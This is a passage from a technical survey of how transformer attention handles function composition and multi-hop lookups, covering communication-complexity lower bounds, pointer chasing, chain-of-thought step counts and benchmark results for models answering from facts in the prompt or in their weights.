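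Two ordinary layers can also compose two functions, so Strassen attention needs only one layer fewer for that task. The difference may be larger for relations, where an item can have many partners, as in deciding whether two researchers have a co-author in common. One layer of Strassen attention can do this. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that one small softmax layer cannot, and they conjecture that no fixed number of small softmax layers is enough.

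### Longer chains in one layer

Composing three functions requires the question and three table entries, one token more than a triple contains, so each term in Strassen attention's sums depends on at most two of the three tables. In *Poly-Attention*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) use a communication problem called myopic pointer jumping to prove that, with bounded precision, both Strassen and third-order attention need more than n^(1−o(1)) heads, nearly one per table entry, to compose three functions.

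They place these mechanisms in a larger family. A polynomial specifies which tokens the exponent compares, with one variable for each token and one term for each product of their vectors:

| Mechanism | Polynomial | Exact running time | Functions one head can compose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | x₁x₂ | n² | 1 |
| Third-order attention | x₁x₂x₃ | n³ | 2 |
| Strassen attention | x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ | n^2.37 | 2 |
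| Chain of r links | x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xᵣxᵣ₊₁ | n² for fixed r | r |

Strassen attention's construction for two functions never uses the term x₃x₁, since it sets the product cₖ · aᵢ to zero. Dropping this term leaves a chain, which is much cheaper to compute. The numerator becomes

Σⱼ exp(aᵢ · bⱼ) vⱼ ⊙ (Σₖ exp(bⱼ · cₖ) v′ₖ),

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The inner sum does not depend on i, so the layer can compute it once for every j and then reuse it. This takes two passes of about n² steps each. In the first pass, every entry of g looks up its successor in f. In the second, the answer position looks up the entry for x.

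A chain of r links works the same way with r passes. If each table has n entries, the prompt has about rn tokens, so the total time is proportional to r³n². A chain with r − 1 links cannot compose r functions. The lookups still happen one after another, because what counts as one layer here contains r successive rounds of attention.

Any polynomial whose variables form a tree, with the products as its branches, also gives a mechanism that takes quadratic time. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that all others take longer, but only under conjectures. Several of these bounds assume the strong exponential time hypothesis. That hypothesis implies the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which AI models disproved in October, so the proofs no longer support those bounds. The bound for Strassen attention relies on a separate conjecture about the Max-2SAT problem. The results on how many functions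 each mechanism can compose do not depend on any of these conjectures.

The paper also gives approximations that run in almost linear time if all entries of the query and key matrices are smaller than about √(log n). These approximations do not help with lookups in long tables, because the scores are then smaller than log n, and a head needs a gap of about log n between scores to pick out one token among n.

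In a small experiment with 51 tokens, one layer of the chain mechanism learned to compose two functions. One layer of ordinary attention did not, and two layers did but needed many more epochs. The chain mechanism took about 1.3 times as long to run as ordinary attention. Small networks with the chain mechanism also reached higher accuracy in the same number of epochs on COGS, a test of whether models can interpret new combinations of familiar words and phrases.

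## How many written intermediate steps composition needs

A single layer fails to compute f(g(x)) because the answer position does not hold g(x) when the layer begins. With chain of thought, the model looks up x in g in a first pass and writes the result as a new token. In the second pass, that token is the answer position, so its query vector depends on g(x), and one lookup in f gives the answer.

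*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) constructs such a layer with one head of dimension six. Starting from the number 1, it repeatedly applies a single table φ. Each input token holds an index i and its entry φ(i), and the latest written token holds the current value v. The head gives the i-th input token the score cos(i − v), which is highest at i = v, and the layer writes φ(v). For the table 3, 5, 4, 2, 1 it writes 3, then 4, then 2. If every generated token counts as a step, including the answer, the layer takes k steps to follow a chain of k links. Whether one layer can use fewer steps depends on the pointer-chasing problem.

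### When one message is missing

Alice and Bob can follow k links with k short messages. They need far more bits if they can send only k − 1 messages, or if Bob has to send the first message even though the chain starts in Alice's table.

The trade-off between batches and reads is easiest to see with a single reader who can request many table entries at once but has to wait for each batch. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (2025) determines this trade-off exactly. Following ten links through ten tables of 1,000 entries each takes ten reads in ten batches. The reader can finish in nine batches by requesting the whole of the next table together with the current entry, but this takes 1,009 reads, and no deterministic method can do it in fewer.

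For Alice and Bob, Pavol Ďuriš and others proved in the 1980s that the number of bits must be proportional to n for any fixed k, and Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson worked out the dependence on k in 1991. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives the sharpest result that allows errors. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a short proof for the case without errors.

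| Result | Bits needed, up to a constant factor | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nisan and Wigderson, 1991 | n − k log n | no |
| Nisan and Wigderson, 1991 | n/k² − k log n | yes |
| Amir Yehudayoff, 2020 | n/k − k log n | yes |
| Mao and colleagues | n/k + k | yes |
| Viola | n, for every k | no |

With a million entries, the subtracted term makes Yehudayoff's formula negative for chains with k above about 220, while the new formula still gives a bound.

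Nisan and Wigderson also found a method that nearly matches the bound. Alice and Bob use shared coin tosses to pick 10n/k indices and send each other their entries at those indices. They then follow the chain as usual, but skip a message when the chain reaches an entry they have already shared. With a million entries per table and 100 links, they share 100,000 entries each. If the tables are random, about one chain in 38,000 misses all the shared entries. The method takes about four million bits, compared with 2,000 bits for sending all 100 messages.

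Viola's proof removes one message at a time. Suppose Bob speaks first. The proof fixes his most likely message and keeps only the tables that would produce it. An entry is predictable if one of its values now has probability at least 2/n, and the proof fixes each such entry to that value. Each fix at least doubles the remaining tables' share of all tables that agree with the fixed entries, so if the message was short, at most n/4 entries get fixed. Alice's first entry is still close to random, so with probability at least one half it points to an entry of Bob's that is still unpredictable. The proof fixes Alice's pointer to one such entry. The rest of the chain is one link shorter and starts in Bob's table, but now Alice speaks first. After the last message, someone has to name an entry that is still unpredictable, so the strategy fails on some input. The argument works whenever the messages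 total at most n/8 bits.

### From written tokens to messages

Peng and colleagues use a one-layer model that writes tokens to construct a conversation of this kind. Alice and Bob combine their tables into one table of 2n entries, in which every entry in Alice's half points into Bob's half and vice versa. The prompt contains this table and a request for the result of applying it K times.

For each token the model writes, Alice sends Bob the softmax sums for her half of the table, as Faye did for Xavier, and Bob sends Alice the sums for his half. Both know the tokens written so far, so each can add those tokens' contributions and work out the next token. R steps therefore take 2R messages with 2RH(d + 1)p bits in total.

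If R is too small, there are too few messages for the chain, and the lower bound requires about n/(2,000K) bits. K steps deliver about 2KHdp bits, so the model fails if 2K²Hdp is less than n/2,000. Peng and colleagues choose

K = (1/100)√(n/(Hdp)),

for which 2K²Hdp is n/5,000. They conclude that one layer needs on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps. The result concerns chains of about that length. Two functions still take only two steps, however long the tables are.

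For the layer with 96 heads, Hdp is 196,608, so K reaches 1 only when n is about two billion, and the result is trivial for a chain of one link. For K = 10, each half of the table needs about 197 billion entries. The bound by Mao and colleagues does not change this order of growth, because the term they removed was negligible for such short chains.

The preprint also miscounts by a factor of two. It treats one application of the combined table as a lookup in Alice's table followed by one in Bob's, but each application is a lookup in only one of the two tables. With 2R messages, the argument therefore rules out only about K/2 steps.

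Barceló and colleagues avoid this loss in their proof by alternating who sends first at each step. Their ordering also works for softmax sums. Once Alice has sent her sums for the first token, Bob knows that token. He can then send his sums for the first and second tokens together, and Alice can reply with hers for the second and third. R steps therefore take R + 1 messages instead of 2R.

If a layer must answer every input correctly, this ordering and Viola's bound together give a much lower threshold. A model that takes only k − 1 steps for k links must fail on some input once n exceeds 16(k − 1)H(d + 1)p. For the 96-head layer and three links, this threshold is about 6.3 million entries per table, whereas Peng and colleagues' formula reaches K = 3 at about 18 billion. But their bound also covers models that are wrong a third of the time, while the lower threshold guarantees only that the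 model fails on at least one input.

### Exactly k steps

Sanford and colleagues proved a similar result for k-hop induction, using a many-player version of pointer chasing. A single causally masked layer needs at least k written tokens before its answer unless its size is at least proportional to n/k⁶. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the bound applies to ten hops only when the prompt is about a million times longer than Hdp, the same scale as in Peng and colleagues' bound. For longer chains, k⁶ grows much faster than K², so this bound requires far longer prompts.

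They also state that a number of tokens proportional to k is enough. The obvious method needs more than one token per hop, because each hop takes two lookups. The layer could write the position of the match in one step and read from the following position in the next.

Barceló and colleagues determined the exact number of steps for hard attention, where each head retrieves only the highest-scoring token. With one head, exactly k steps are needed whenever n > 2k, for any dimension and precision.

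At each step, the head's scores rank all possible statements of the form "entry i is j", and the head retrieves the highest-ranked statement that is true of the input. Suppose an opponent tries to waste the model's steps by filling in the table as the model runs. At each step, the opponent picks the highest-ranked statement whose entry is still open and whose value j is neither 1 nor already used, and makes it true. After k − 1 steps, at most k − 1 entries are fixed. The opponent then sets all the remaining entries to a single unused number y.

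A chain starting at 1 can pass through each fixed entry only once, because the entries' values are all different and none of them is 1. So it must reach y by the k-th link, and it stays there because y points to itself. The model gave its answer before y was fixed, so the opponent can choose a y that makes the answer wrong.

With several heads, this argument no longer gives the exact number of steps, so Barceló and colleagues use pointer chasing instead. For each head, Alice and Bob only have to compare the best match in her half of the table with the best in his, which takes about 2 log n bits from each of them. Barceló and colleagues conclude that a model with any fixed number of heads still needs k steps once n is large enough. By Viola's bound, a table of about 221,000 entries is large enough for 96 heads and three links.

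Some of this difficulty comes from hard attention itself. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string of bits also takes k steps with any fixed number of heads, if the string is long enough. Alice and Bob can solve that problem with very few bits, since Alice can tell Bob how many 1s her half contains. A softmax head can count by averaging, which a hard-attention head can't do.

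### Why depth can save steps

For 1,024 hops, a single layer needs at least 1,024 written tokens unless it is very large, while the doubling construction needs twelve layers and no written tokens.

Pointer doubling works because each layer updates the pointers at every position. A one-layer model computes the keys and values of the table entries directly from the prompt, and each token it writes adds one position without changing those entries. To double its jumps, the model would have to write out a whole new table of pointers, which takes n tokens per doubling.

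Sanford and colleagues note that extra layers can imitate a chain of thought if depth grows in proportion to the number of written tokens. They leave open how models with more than one layer benefit from writing tokens. Because of doubling, adding layers and writing tokens seem to combine well. A six-layer model can make 16 hops in one pass, so it could in principle make 1,024 hops in 64 passes by writing down where each pass ended.

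Written tokens have a clear advantage in the task of L chained lookups with the query at the end, where doubling is impossible. Small models with L masked layers cannot solve this task, but Chen and colleagues point out that one small layer can if it writes L tokens. In the timetable example, the layer would write "chemistry", then "Ito", and answer with the room. It would have to attach "Tuesday" to each token it writes, because a first-layer query can use only the information at its own position.

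Unlike earlier proofs that chain of thought helps, this one does not rely on conjectures about circuits. For a 28-layer Qwen model, however, the theorem first applies at a prompt length that takes more than 10³⁴ digits to write, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026).

### Token counts for models of any fixed depth

For deeper models, most results classify problems by how the number of written tokens grows with the prompt. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey them for models with a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of precision:

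| Written tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to n | only problems solvable in time n² |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |

(The last two rows assume attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions.)

A chain of order log n tokens can hold little information, which helps explain the second row. With a fixed vocabulary, writing a single position number already takes about log n tokens. There are only polynomially many chains of that length, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, a transformer with any fixed number of layers and a fixed vocabulary therefore needs more than order log n intermediate tokens to find the end of a long chain of lookups.

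In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) obtain much larger lower bounds from a simplified model of a transformer. They cut the prompt at an arbitrary point. The computation on the part after the cut can use a short summary of the earlier part, computed without knowledge of what follows, and a few tokens that it selects from the earlier part. The size of the summary and the number of tokens must not grow with n.

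In this model, composition is among the hard tasks that need the fewest written tokens. Following k links through one table takes at most k written tokens, even if n is far larger than k. Without written tokens, the task is impossible once k grows with n. Deciding whether most of n bits are ones takes a number of tokens at least proportional to n, as does deciding whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of m. Deciding whether a path leads from one point to another takes a number proportional to the number of arrows. In composition, each link determines where the model looks next, so the model can ignore most of the table, whereas the other tasks can depend on nearly every token.

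The proof of such a bound uses two prompts that have different correct answers but that the model cannot distinguish at any step. The summaries are the same for both prompts, and each prompt contains enough decoy tokens to absorb all the attention. The model therefore writes the same intermediate steps for both prompts and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

The original version of the model has a loophole that lets it solve any problem with n + 1 written tokens. If it first copies the whole prompt, one side of any cut contains a complete copy, and local computation is unlimited. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore also require that the model be able to compute the summary itself under the same limits. With this requirement, majority takes at most order n log n tokens and the path problem at most order n².

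They compared the bounds with GPT-5.2 on inputs of 5 to 101 items, with 500 examples per size. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy on all three tasks soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with the input. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on two of the tasks at 101 items. These counts partly reflect how the models tend to reason. When GPT-5.2 had to reason in exactly 200 words, it still solved two of the tasks almost perfectly at the largest size, while limits of 50 and 100 words lowered its accuracy. The linear growth is therefore consistent with the theorems, but it is weak evidence that a model needs that many tokens.

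When a task has several acceptable outputs, the chain of intermediate steps must also be at least as long as the sequence of choices the model has to commit to in order, according to *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026). Composition has only one correct answer, so this requirement does not increase the number of steps it needs.

### Which tasks a model can solve without its chain

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the accuracy of a model whose chain of thought is erased before it answers. The bound, called the task's ceiling, is the best accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on the task. Any fixed number of forward passes is such a circuit, so if the chain is replaced by filler tokens or a restatement of the question, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

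Their main example resembles the permutation problem used for the depth bound by Ran-Milo and colleagues. The input is a list of n elements of A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five items, and the model must output their product. As n grows, the ceiling on the model's accuracy approaches one in 60, the accuracy of guessing. That claim assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, since otherwise a circuit of fixed depth could compute the product exactly.

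He and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on products of 8 to 128 elements. Models that wrote a chain of intermediate steps, giving the running product after each element, solved every length, but their accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Among models trained to write chains of various lengths, only those that wrote one step per element solved the task. Models without a chain were accurate on short products and failed on longer ones, and those with more layers failed at greater lengths.

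On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain of thought lowered open reasoning models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower scores, but shuffling its tokens lowered them as much as erasing it did. Nobody knows the ceiling of these benchmarks, so the drop shows how much these models depend on their chains, but not whether a different model could answer without one.

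## Questions whose facts are in the prompt

The theorems are about questions like the one on Chopin's father, where the prompt contains every fact the model needs. Peng and colleagues included six similar short questions in their paper, with the answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard gave in January 2024. In one, Fayes is west of Xaive, Jill is north of Ken, and Fayes is south of Ken, and the question is where Ken is relative to Xaive. The correct answer is northwest, but GPT-3.5 answered east, GPT-4 answered northeast, and Bard answered that there was not enough information. In another, Jan was born a year after Nancy, who is seven years older than John. Jan is therefore six years older than John, but GPT-4 and Bard answered eight years and GPT-3.5 answered eight days.

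The three chatbots gave 17 wrong answers out of 18. GPT-4 gave the only correct one, inferring that Aya has a grandchild from the facts that Aya is Bob's father and Bob is Cindy's mother.

These errors do not demonstrate the limit that Peng and colleagues proved, which applies to a single layer that must answer at once. The chatbots had many layers and were free to reason step by step. The prompts were also tiny. A table with three entries contains fewer than five bits, while one head of dimension 64 with 16-bit numbers can output 1,024. Few of the questions are function composition, and for two of them the correct answer is "not enough information". If Alice and Tim are both younger than Bob, for example, either could be the younger of the two. These two questions test whether a model notices that facts are missing, whereas in function composition two complete tables always determine f(g(x)).

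### Multiplication, puzzles and familiar sub-steps

Peng and colleagues cite *Faith and Fate* (2023) as systematic evidence. In that paper, Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. They drew the solution of each problem as a graph of elementary steps, which shows how many steps must be done in sequence. As problems grew, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time.

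They then fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on examples of the tasks, including 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it to write out every step, and when they kept training it long after its accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for one run.

Dziri and colleagues explain this by pattern matching. They counted how often the partial computations in each test problem had occurred in the training data, and found far more familiar ones in the problems the model solved. This is a correlation, but other results also suggest that the models used shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, and the models learned this pattern whether or not they wrote out the steps. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit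 number, a size not in the training data, 82 per cent of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the steps.

When the models wrote out their steps, nearly all the early steps were correct, but the share of correct steps fell towards zero deeper in the graph. More errors came from applying a correct operation to a wrong earlier result than from using a wrong operation. Dziri and colleagues prove that if each step fails independently with probability ε, and later errors seldom cancel earlier ones, the chance of a correct answer after n steps falls roughly like (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 2 per cent error rate per step, the answer after 50 steps is correct about 36 per cent of the time.

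This limit does not depend on attention. It would also apply to a person who makes mistakes at a constant rate, and writing down the steps does not remove it. Peng and colleagues warn that "compositionality", the word Dziri and colleagues use for their tasks, is an informal category much broader than function composition. None of the three tasks requires a model to look something up in a table and use the result for another lookup.

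### One distracting chain

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, tested whether language models can combine two facts given in the prompt. A typical prompt assigns a species to a genus and the genus to a family, all with invented names, and ends with "is classified under the family". The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 usually gave the correct family when the prompt contained only that chain. When the researchers added a second chain with different names, the probability of the right answer dropped by half. With more chains, the model gave every family about the same probability. It could evidently distinguish families from genera but could not identify which family the species belonged to.

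To find out how a network could come to guess like this, they trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer on prompts with five chains. For the first few hundred training steps, it also guessed among the five endings. In each chain the middle name occurs twice, once at the end of the first fact and once at the start of the second. The first occurrence counted for the name as an answer and the second counted against it, so the two cancelled out and only the endings were left as candidates.

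After about 800 steps, accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The first layer now copied each name into the position of the name that followed it. At the last token, the second layer used the species to fetch the genus, and the third used the genus to fetch the family. Training thus led the network to follow one link per layer, a simpler method than doubling, even though doubling was also possible. Doubling would also take three layers for two links, so Guo and colleagues could distinguish the two methods only by looking at where the heads attended.

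Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. Afterwards it gave the right answer a high probability even in prompts with five chains. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but adds no layers, heads or precision, so the original failure cannot have been caused by a limit on what the architecture can compute. They infer that Llama had switched to the same layer-by-layer lookup as the small network. They base this on Llama succeeding with more chains than it had trained on, which is weaker evidence than the attention patterns they have for the small network.

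Distractors also make it hard to compare chains of different lengths. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), a question with N links comes with N distracting chains. GPT-4o's score for overlap with the correct answer, out of 100, fell from 52.8 for two links to 36.5 for four, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 52.8 to 36.1. Some of that decline must come from the additional distractors.

### Following links forwards and backwards

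*Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024) uses the longest prompts, up to 630,000 tokens. They are filled with pairs of random 32-character codes, where the second code of one pair can be the first code of another. The model is given a starting code and must write only the code at the end of the chain, up to 25 links away. A code is about 25 tokens in GPT-4o, so writing the answer takes many forward passes, but the model must already have followed the chain to get the first token right.

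They estimated how long the prompt could be before accuracy fell below 75 per cent. For a single lookup, GPT-4o stayed above that threshold up to its full limit of 214,000 characters. For five links, the estimate was 7,000 characters, or about 90 pairs, for GPT-4o and 4,000 characters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models they list did not reach 75 per cent at any length. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

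Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when the links appeared in the prompt in the order they had to be followed. When the researchers replaced the codes with sentences about invented Roman events, the models followed almost no chains whose links appeared in reverse order.

The theory of causal masks does not predict this preference, because pointer doubling can in principle follow a chain in either direction in about log k layers. It works for the backward chains of k-hop induction, and it can also work for a forward chain of known length. In the forward case, each pair stores a pointer to the earlier pair that leads to it, the number of hops each pointer spans doubles with each layer, and the last token attends to the pair whose pointer leads back to the starting code. The preference more likely comes from training, perhaps because most texts introduce things in the order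 readers need them.

### Current models with reasoning switched off

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested 15 open models with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, none of which could write anything before answering. In one test, the prompt lists the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, each with three neighbours on average, and asks about the points exactly k links from a given start. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron scored as follows, and the other 12 models showed the same pattern:

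| Question | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one such point | 99–100% | 9–40% | 12–24% |
| List all such points | 71–100% | at most 12% | at most 12% |
| Count them | 43–69% | at most 16% | at most 16% |

They also asked whether a particular point was exactly k links away. Accuracy on this yes-or-no question fell from at least 93 per cent for one link to between 49 and 56 per cent for three.

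The scores for naming a point look even worse compared with random guessing. In a network of 55 points with these proportions, on average about 8 points are two links from the start and 13 or 14 are three links away. A random guess would therefore be right about 14 per cent of the time for two links and 25 per cent for three. None of the three models did better than a random guess at three links.

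The second test uses chains of facts from the public database Wikidata, such as the birth year of a film's director. Detkov and colleagues replaced all the names with invented ones, so that the models could not answer from memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. Here the models did far better. All three answered at least 94 per cent of questions correctly for chains of up to three links. Kimi then declined steadily:

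| Links | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi's accuracy | 100% | 99% | 81% | 58% | 29% |

DeepSeek's accuracy fell to chance at five links and Nemotron's at six. When the prompt used real names, the models could also use their memory, and accuracy at six links was 36 to 71 per cent.

Only the second test is function composition, because each item leads to exactly one other and the question names the relation to use at every step. In the network test, all connections look alike, a point has several neighbours, and a correct answer must not be reachable by a shorter route. A model can easily step from the start to a neighbour and straight back. This task is closer to the graph searches described earlier, for which the known construction needs a width proportional to the number of points. Failure at two links in a network is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can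 compute f(g(x)).

Kimi lost almost no accuracy up to three links, then lost 18 per cent of its remaining accuracy at the fourth, 28 per cent at the fifth and half at the sixth. If each link carried the same risk of error, accuracy would have fallen by the same factor each time. The growing losses would make sense if the model ran out of layers in which to do the next lookup. But the prompt also grew, from 51 facts for three links to 102 for six, so length and distraction may explain part of the decline.

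*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) predicts an "accuracy cliff" of roughly this kind when a question requires more information than the model can handle in one pass. Like the error bound for a single layer, it uses Fano's inequality. However, it calculates the information demand using a formula based on the number of links and the prompt length, and the cliff comes mainly from assuming that demand grows faster than linearly with the number of links. Kimi's results are compatible with that formula but do not explain where the demand comes from.

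The strongest closed models can do more without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measures this ability by how long a person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and reports much higher scores on tasks that require serial reasoning, including one called n-hop-look-up. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The benchmarks also cover mathematics, code and recall of facts, so the times in minutes can't be converted into a number of links. Still, the limits of the open models in *ImplicitHop* should not be taken as limits for Astra.

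Astra may also have more depth than its number of distinct layers suggests. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. In the small models described earlier, this worked as well as adding layers for k-hop induction.

### What written reasoning changes

School mathematics problems also put all their facts in the prompt, and the number of calculations gives a rough measure of how many steps must follow one another. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* compared answers with and without written reasoning on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems. Qwen-2.5-32B, an older open model, scored as follows:

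| Calculations needed | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54% | 54% | 18% | 7% |
| Written reasoning | 98% | 95% | 92% | 93% |

The last column has only 14 problems, but the difference between the rows is already clear in the earlier columns. The difference remained when the researcher replaced the names and numbers in the problems, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. The paper concludes that the architecture causes the gap. The test with new names and numbers does not establish this, since a model might also fail because its training never taught it to do five calculations in a single pass.

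The architectural explanation has better support for products of permutations, because that task has a known limit if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. He et al. described the problem in words to open reasoning models and found that their performance also dropped to the baseline when their chain of thought was erased.

Even with written reasoning, models fail once chains get long enough. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave reasoning models yes-or-no deduction problems of increasing depth. Accuracy fell sharply for most of them beyond ten steps. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 to a depth of 12 but was near chance at 22. GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate up to 16 and declined at 20 to 22. Newer models have since overtaken both.

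These curves do not fit a constant error rate per step, which would make accuracy fall fastest at the beginning. The prompts also grew longer with depth, although they stayed well within the models' advertised limits, so the sudden drops may have more to do with input length than with the number of steps.

In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps from 5 to 50 while keeping the task's content the same. The strongest models still had meaningful accuracy at 50 steps on one of the three tasks, which is to follow and update symbolic pointers. Across all tasks, 14.5 per cent of correct answers came after a wrong intermediate step. That share is much lower than in GPT-3's multiplications, but it means that a correct answer does not prove that a model followed the chain.

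No theorem about chain of thought predicts failure at these lengths. One small layer can follow k links by writing about k tokens, and these models have many layers and can write thousands of tokens. They therefore err by failing to carry out a procedure that their architecture allows.

### Breaking points far below the thresholds

The failures without written reasoning are also far outside the range of the theorems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* lists the dimensions of three open models, from which one can calculate when the one-layer theorem would apply to a layer of each:

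| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Entries per table before the one-layer bound applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 28 | about 4,700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | about 5,300 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 40 | about 6,500 |

All three use heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers. In the Wikidata test, the true chain and its 16 decoys provide 17 facts for each step. A table with 17 entries, each with 17 possible values, contains about 70 bits, while a single layer of Qwen-2.5-7B delivers more than 57,000. Guo and colleagues' prompts had at most five chains. Models therefore begin to fail on tables several hundred times smaller than those on which a single layer must fail.

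The models in the table have a similar margin in depth. Following six links takes seven layers at one link per layer, or five with doubling if the order of the facts allows it, and each model has at least 28 layers. The depth bounds described earlier apply only to far longer chains or prompts.

Insufficient training most plausibly explains the failures at two links, because 1,000 examples were enough to remove them in Llama 2. The evidence for longer chains is less direct. Yao and colleagues found that models using facts stored in their weights needed exponentially more training data as the number of links grew. If the same is true of facts in the prompt, ordinary text may contain too few examples that state the end of a five-link chain without mentioning the links in between.

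A shortage of usable layers could produce the same pattern. A model that follows one link per layer has to start early, but its first layers are also needed to work out what the words in the prompt refer to. It could then run out of layers after a few links, even though the same network arranged better would follow many more. Depth would limit the model in practice, but because of the method it learned rather than its architecture.

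Fine-tuning on long chains could help separate the two explanations. If 1,000 six-link examples raised Kimi's accuracy as quickly as Llama's rose on two links, a lack of suitable training would be the more likely cause. If accuracy still broke down after a few more links, and models with more layers could follow longer chains before this happened, limited depth would be the better explanation.

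## Questions whose facts are stored in the weights

The bounds from communication complexity do not apply when the prompt contains no facts and a model has to answer a question, such as when Chopin's father was born, from what it memorised in training. In the proof for a single layer, Faye needs a long message because only she knows the table f. If f is stored in the weights, it is part of the position-wise function, which Xavier can also use, so Faye has nothing to send.

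When the facts are stored in the weights, attention only has to bring the question to the answer position. With 500 names and 20 relations such as "father" or "teacher", a question made of one name and four relations contains about 26 bits, while a layer with 12 heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers delivers 12,288 bits. The theorems allow any position-wise function, so a single layer could gather the question and look up the answer in a table of all possible questions.

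A real network cannot store such a list once chains get longer. The 500 names have only 10,000 facts between them, but there are 80 million four-link questions. The network therefore has to look up one fact after another, and it matters which layers hold which facts. Suppose a model stores birth dates in layers 5 to 8 and fathers in layers 10 to 15. When asked for the birth date of someone's father, it finds "Nicolas" only after passing the layers that could supply his date of birth, so it fails even though it can answer each single question. To find a father's father, it would need to store the same facts in two places or run the same layers twice.

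### Finding the name in between

In 2022, Ofir Press and others introduced the term "compositionality gap" for cases where a model knows both facts but fails the question that combines them. Later studies looked inside models for the intermediate item, or bridge entity, which is Nicolas in the Chopin question. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) changed prompts to refer indirectly to a particular person, such as Stevie Wonder, and measured how strongly the model's internal vectors pointed to that person's name. In about 70 per cent of cases, the later layers pointed to the name more strongly after the change. Chance alone would give about 50 per cent, so this is real but modest evidence that the models recalled the name. The evidence that they went on to use it was weaker.

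*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Eden Biran and others, in which models often retrieved the bridge entity correctly but did not use it in the higher layers. Biran and others suspected that the models retrieved it too late. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected some wrong answers.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested how late in the network the intermediate item can arrive and still be used. For questions about the head of state of the country that someone is a citizen of, Shi replaced the model's vector at the last token of the country's description with the one it forms for the country's name in a neutral sentence. Doing this in the early to middle layers (2 to 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B) raised accuracy from between 3 and 6 per cent to between 20 and 26 per cent. Naming the country in the question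 gave 22 to 34 per cent, so the replacement achieved most of the possible gain. Replacing the vector in late layers did not help. This is direct evidence that a model can have the right intermediate item and still fail because the item arrives after the layers that start to use it.

### Facts learned one at a time

A model tested on real facts may have seen the answer to the combined question in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o on fictional facts. The models learned each fact and could combine two of them when they wrote out the steps. Otherwise, they could combine two facts only if the facts had appeared together in training or were in the prompt. If the facts came from separate documents, accuracy without written steps was no better than chance. Balesni and others also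 tried to make the models store the facts in the order they would need them, but this did not solve the problem.

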